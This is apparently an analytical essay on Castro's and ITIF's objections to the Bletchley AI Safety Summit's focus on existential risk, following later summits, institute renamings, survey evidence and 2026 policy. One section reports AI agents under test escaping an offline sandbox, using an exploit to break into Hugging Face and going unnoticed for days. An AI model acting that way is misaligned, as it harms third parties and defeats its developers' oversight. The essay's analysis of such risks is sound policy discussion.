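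The British government assumed the opposite. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers told MPs that "we must tackle the risks" in order to seize the benefits. People may adopt a technology more readily if they think somebody has checked it. In November 2023, neither side had much evidence about how summit rhetoric affected a hospital's decision to buy software.

Castro's complaint that there was no summit on AI's benefits is stronger, and people with different politics supported it. Hawes and Hall wanted more international work on how AI could improve lives, and proposed the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a guide. They feared that people who thought only about risks might misunderstand them.

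### Castro's alternative

Castro does not object to AI safety itself. He writes that "virtually all stakeholders" accept the need for some guardrails and disagree only about what to do. In his view, the United States should have used the summit to recruit other countries to the standards it was developing with industry and seek recognition for its new safety institute. The institute could then produce common definitions of terms such as "frontier models", guidelines for red teaming, and methods for testing and validating AI models.

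These proposals are useful. Without agreed definitions and methods, two governments could test the same model and reach different conclusions only because they had measured different things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly complained that the summit's outcomes lacked the precision companies needed for high-risk uses of AI.

But the American government was already doing much of this. Harris announced the institute in the speech he criticises, and said that American domestic policies were meant to "serve as a model for global policy". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented the week's announcements as demonstrating American leadership. The leaders at Bletchley also discussed definitions. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, recalls that the final closed session covered what level of capability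 or complexity makes an AI system dangerous.

Test methods can't replace a discussion of risk either, because somebody has to decide what to test for. Checking whether a model will help design a pathogen requires different experts and experiments from checking whether it deceives its operators. A government that ruled out loss of control as too speculative would have no reason to develop tests for deception, and would lack the evidence that could settle whether the risk is real. The science was also immature. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "exceptionally challenging" to guarantee the safety of systems that can take a broad range of actions in open-ended settings.

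Castro's programme consists of standards, testing and faster adoption, with nothing specific on bias, privacy, wrongful arrests or any other harm AI was already doing. General test methods might catch some of these problems, but he does not ask for that. He worries that the focus on existential risk would draw attention away from innovation, and does not argue that it was also drawing attention away from existing harms.

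### Kak's objections to the same agenda

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute also disliked the agenda, but her reasons had little in common with Castro's. In her address to ministers and company executives on the second day, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023), she warned that a few private companies were coming to dominate the economy and social institutions. She said that ever larger models increased demand for resources that few companies control, and named Nvidia's near monopoly and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She blamed regulators for acting too slowly on the business model that made these companies rich.

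Kak thought the voluntary testing agreement would stay "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national law. She wanted enforceable consequences when tests revealed harm, and no wide release of a system until its developer had shown it had dealt with the risks. That is a heavier burden than anything in the declaration, and Castro would surely have opposed it. Kak also asked what would happen to the systems already on the market, which have known effects on work, privacy and information.

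Kak and Castro used the same speech by Harris in opposite ways. Castro quoted the line about humanity's existence as proof that the United States had embraced doomsday thinking, while Kak cited the passage about denied healthcare and false imprisonment to support a broader idea of safety. Castro hoped that the hosts of later summits might focus on accelerating innovation and adoption. Kak wanted meetings "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". The computer scientist Wendy Hall was closer to Kak, and in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall, 2023) she urged the next hosts to engage the technology giants on safety problems that were affecting communities at the time. Opposition to the Bletchley agenda was broad, but much of it does not support Castro's remedy.

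### The case for the declaration

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used the declaration's own wording and welcomed a consensus on "catastrophic harms", rather than celebrating an official endorsement of extinction fears as Castro might have expected. He was encouraged that countries from Kenya to China had agreed. His reservations were about detail. His team found that the safety policies six leading companies had published the week before still left out important information. He wanted outside experts to oversee the policies and the South Korean summit to agree on international standards, which overlaps with what Castro wanted. He also insisted that frontier risk "must not detract" from work on bias, privacy and the other concrete harms in the declaration.

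Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, disagreed with Castro about the summit's results. He called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement" and pointed to the commitment on testing, the two safety institutes and the scientific report led by Bengio. These are more concrete than Castro's commentary suggests. But Cuéllar exaggerated the testing commitment by writing that twenty-eight governments, including China's, had joined it. The group was much smaller and did not include China. Cuéllar was also not a detached observer, since he says that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit and had argued for pre-release testing and an international scientific panel.

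Cuéllar also reports that the delegates argued about scope, with some urging the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs. A month later, Hawes and Hall thought it reasonable to argue that these problems belonged at the centre of the summit, and to suspect that technology companies had influenced the choice of theme. But they found it "not obvious" that cooperation on long-term risk had materially held back joint efforts on nearer-term risks, which had begun in other organisations and were slow for their own political reasons. This was an informed judgement, but it was too early for anyone to have measured the effect.

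Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later examined part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's account of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

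The experiments weaken the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. But ministers have limited staff and time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Testing Castro's own prediction would require a different experiment that measures support for funding and using AI.

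### Omaar's statement to the Senate

On 6 December 2023, Hodan Omaar presented ITIF's view to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios, the other participants included Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky set up. Bourgon told the senators that developers would soon build systems that surpass people at most tasks, and that people would lose control of these systems unless they first came to understand them better.

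Omaar was more careful with terms than Castro and began by defining existential harm. The statement gives accidents, misuse and structural disruption as the three routes to such harm. As an example of disruption, Omaar describes an AI system that could find a rival's nuclear forces. Each side in a nuclear standoff holds back because the other could retaliate, and a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first.

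The statement then develops its comparison between fears of "God-like AI", a phrase the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that spring, and earlier fears about the Large Hadron Collider. In 2001 the physicists Stephen Giddings and Scott Thomas wrote that the collider could become a black hole factory if space had more than three dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, still answers questions about black holes on its website. Physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been a mistake.

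The collider analogy is a fair warning about dramatic language, but we can learn little about AI from it. Physicists had independent evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and there is no comparable evidence for superintelligent machines. The collider was also a single project whose builders could study the danger before switching it on, whereas competing companies build AI models and release a stronger one every few months. If anything, the episode supports investigating an unlikely disaster carefully, then going ahead if the results are reassuring.

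Omaar accepted the need for investigation because experts disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and policymakers cannot tell which of them are right. Castro had cited the same disagreement as a reason not to endorse the concern.

Omaar's main proposal was an institute modelled on the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of extraterrestrial life. The institute would define AGI, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival, and plan whom to notify and how. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could submit reports. Omaar preferred this to an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because AI safety research was so new that a panel might produce only a "brittle consensus".

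The proposal also has weaknesses. Astronomers can only wait for a signal from space, but AGI would come from companies that governments could inspect during development. A warning issued once AGI exists may come too late, especially if the developer has chosen not to participate. The proposal would also miss a model that falls short of AGI but can help someone make a biological weapon.

Omaar's statement softens Castro's position on whether governments should study existential risk, but it barely changes his position on regulation. The proposed institute would have no power to inspect a company or delay a release, and Omaar recommended no limits on training more capable models.

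## What has happened since, and how ITIF's claims have fared

Castro had hoped the hosts of later summits would turn to innovation and adoption. They did within fifteen months, mostly because governments had changed and wanted growth.

### The later summits

The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept to the Bletchley agenda. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that scientists presented an interim version of the safety report agreed at Bletchley. A wider group of companies also presented safety frameworks describing how they will test and secure their models.

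France then renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a €200 billion investment fund. The American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Organisations that wanted to discuss security threats had to hire hotel rooms around the city. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

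The American position had reversed. In 2023 Castro had criticised Washington for endorsing talk of existential threats. A new administration insisted, according to a *Times* report cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the summit's statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. It still refused to sign. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was vague on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

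India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called it a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI, and Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, describe a similar shift since Bletchley. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents it as a consensus on using AI for growth and social good. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also reported a "$200 billion boost". Control was still on the agenda. According to India's Prime Minister's Office, Narendra Modi said that AI should have an "open sky" while command stayed in human hands, and compared it to a GPS that suggests a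 route and leaves the driver to decide.

Castro had complained in 2023 that world leaders had never held a comparable summit on the benefits of AI, and the New Delhi summit largely addressed that complaint. It did less to advance his other aim of having the United States recruit countries to its own standards. India used the meeting to present itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China.

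### The renamed institutes

The Center for Data Innovation's view of Britain's AI Safety Institute changed quickly. In *Digital Transformation Should Be at the Heart of the UK's Economic Agenda*, Bhatti and Lisinska (2024) asked the new Labour government to fund the institute properly and make it an independent agency. The institute had already tested five leading models, and they saw this testing as a way to manage risk without regulation. They opposed special rules for the few companies building the most capable models, and wanted regulators to deal with harms such as deepfake pornography before "hypothetical concerns such as AI becoming self-aware".

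In January 2025 Ayesha Bhatti, who led the Center for Data Innovation's work on British and EU digital policy, welcomed the UK government's new plan for AI-led growth. In *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway*, she listed an "excessive focus on AI safety" among Britain's earlier missteps. A month later, just after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that they should have made it an "AI Solutions Institute", a global hub for advice on putting AI to use. She said the new name only drew attention to the institute's "limited relevance".

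In November, Bhatti and Lisinska wanted the institute to be independent, partly to reassure companies that its "core mission is fixed". By February, Bhatti wanted ministers to replace that mission. This is at odds with the November argument, even though someone can value safety testing and still think that Britain talked about safety too much.

Her judgement about relevance has not held up well. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before anyone deployed the models in critical infrastructure. This also counts against Castro's view that Britain was misguided to specialise in extreme risks, because Britain gained access to American technology that larger countries did not get.

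The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. The new name fits what Castro had asked for in 2023, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed giving it much more to do. According to LawAI, the Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, give it $100 million a year and have it supervise independent organisations that audit frontier AI companies. The act would also require the companies to report incidents.

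The Center for Data Innovation called the core of the bill "a step in the right direction", according to a news clip from ITIF (2026). It asked the sponsors to clarify the auditors' accountability and to let the bill's compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a model counts as frontier, change over time. Eighteen months earlier, its analysts had advised Britain against singling out frontier companies at all. The bill may also have appealed to ITIF because, according to the clip's headline, it would freeze state consumer protections for three years.

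By August 2026 the Center was working on how to draft such rules. In the Center's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado described frontier models as a category meant to capture risks such as "mass casualties or billion-dollar damage", and warned that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models. Castro had wanted the Bletchley summit to do this work on definitions.

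### Adoption and investment

Castro's main prediction was that calling AI an existential threat would seriously undermine support for deploying and adopting it. Figures ITIF cites show that AI use is widespread but uneven. An October 2026 post on ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page cites survey research in which more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one out of six. Another post says that 5.3 percent of enterprises in OECD countries used AI for cybersecurity in 2025, more than double the share in 2021. ITIF says these were about a quarter of the enterprises using AI, which implies that roughly one in five enterprises used AI for any purpose.

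Investors have not been deterred either. The French pledge alone was several times the $25.2 billion invested in generative AI worldwide in 2023, although the pledge may not be fulfilled and the two figures measure different things.

None of this refutes Castro, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2024 if Sunak had not read out the extinction statement. Models became much more capable and cheaper over the same years, which could easily have hidden a modest loss of support. Castro could also point out that governments had dropped the extinction theme by early 2025, so some of the growth came afterwards. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that Bletchley did serious and lasting damage to adoption.

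Fear of extinction does not seem to be the main reason where public hostility has held AI back. ITIF attributes the cancellation of $260 billion of data-centre investment in 2026 to growing opposition to such projects. The disputes described in its posts concern electricity prices, infrastructure costs and other local matters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. They report that concern rose in message tests with 1,063 people when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If warnings of extinction move people so little, they are unlikely to have put many off using a chatbot at work.

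Castro has a better case on the development of new models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. In July, employees of the leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Fear of extreme risks has clearly strengthened support for limits on development, but the events of 2026 did more to prompt these proposals than the 2023 declaration did.

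### Attention to present harms

Other critics of Bletchley thought that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi remain the most direct test of this. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with a few lines of text, except for a control group, which read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

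Headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it.

In one result that pointed the other way, people in the second study who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. A small distraction effect is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants also read only a handful of headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, so the studies are a poor test of the effect of years of news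 coverage.

Governments might still behave differently from newspaper readers, and two events provide a rough test. When the organisers in Paris pushed existential risk aside, Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well. When Britain renamed its institute, Bhatti observed that the institute would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation. If attention to extreme risks had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have gained in Paris. It seems to have lost ground in both cases, probably because governments had become less interested in AI's harms generally.

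### The break-in at Hugging Face

In December 2025 Castro still called the danger speculative. ITIF (2025), summarising his article for *The Dispatch*, said that proposals to ban superintelligence rested on "speculation, not evidence" and that current systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". He preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

On 16 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the agents escaped from a test environment meant to be offline, reached the internet and used a previously unknown exploit. No employee had told them to do this, and OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days.

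Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own, which ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) tracks. Participants in the Bletchley round table on loss of control thought the AI of 2023 was fairly easy to control. That reassurance is now out of date, because OpenAI lost control of its own system for several days and another company suffered the damage.

The Center accepted much of this. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), David Kertai wrote of "rogue" agents without irony and opposed bills that would let the government order a shutdown. He argued that a shutdown mechanism would attract hackers and that a developer may be unable to stop an openly released model running on somebody else's computers. He added that officials would first have to know which system to stop, and OpenAI did not publicly connect the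 attack to its own systems until four days later. OpenAI also had to revoke credentials, rebuild compromised infrastructure and quarantine model weights, and stopping the agents would have done none of this. These are sensible objections to relying on a kill switch, but weaker objections to having one as one of several safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also took loss of control seriously and wanted better test environments without a pause in development.

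### Castro's answer in September 2026

Castro, by then president of ITIF, kept his main position. In ITIF's (2026) statement on the Sanders and Casar bill, he said that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" and supported more safety research and testing alongside development. He argued this more fully on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Castro replied that such a number had no empirical basis, since there is no record of past cases to calculate it from.

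Castro then set out what would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome any remaining obstacles. Castro said researchers had demonstrated some of these steps "in controlled settings", but there was little evidence the whole sequence would happen in the real world.

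He is right that nobody can calculate the probability from data, but the length of the chain does not make the probability tiny. If each of his five steps had a 63 percent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all five would be about 10 percent. Nobody can measure those figures either, so this doesn't vindicate Hubinger, but somebody who finds every step moderately likely will arrive at a number like his.

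"Controlled settings" was also too generous a description two months after the Hugging Face incident. The agents involved obtained credentials, reached the internet and went unnoticed for days, and they did this to a real company. Those actions are small versions of two of Castro's steps. An AI system does not need to want to hurt people to do this kind of damage, and most arguments about loss of control concern systems that do harm while pursuing some other goal. Castro's remark that no AI has ever had "an independent goal of eliminating humans" therefore addresses a narrower worry than the one most researchers have.

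The incident fell far short of human extinction. OpenAI contained the agents, which damaged computer systems but killed nobody. Breaking out of a sandbox is much easier than surviving a determined effort by governments and companies to shut a system down. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that AI agents can exceed the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system could end humanity. They do make some of the early steps more plausible.

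Castro also argued that capability and safety can improve together, because a stronger model may be better at following constraints and may help researchers find flaws. He wrote that the evidence does not establish that more capable AI is "inevitably" harder to control. The evidence also does not establish that safety will keep up. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November in which the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not prove that stronger models are harder to control, but it is a reason not to assume that they will be easier to control.

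On research, Castro had moved close to the Bletchley signatories. He wrote that potentially catastrophic risks "justify research precisely because uncertainty remains", and he wanted companies and governments to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and study alignment. Omaar had told the Senate much the same in 2023. Castro's remaining disagreement was with people who wanted to slow AI development.

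### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, returned to the subject of Bletchley. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants G20 members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

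The leaders of the AI Security Institute had told Burnham in their letter the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. According to Faisal, they also said that companies were already using AI to build new models. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding equity. The lack of methods for guaranteeing that AI is safe is a good reason to keep people able to intervene, whatever one thinks of Hubinger's 10 percent figure.

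Burnham's proposal is easier for ITIF to accept than Sunak's reading of the extinction statement was. Two of the compact's main measures resemble the incident monitoring and audits that Castro had recommended a year earlier.
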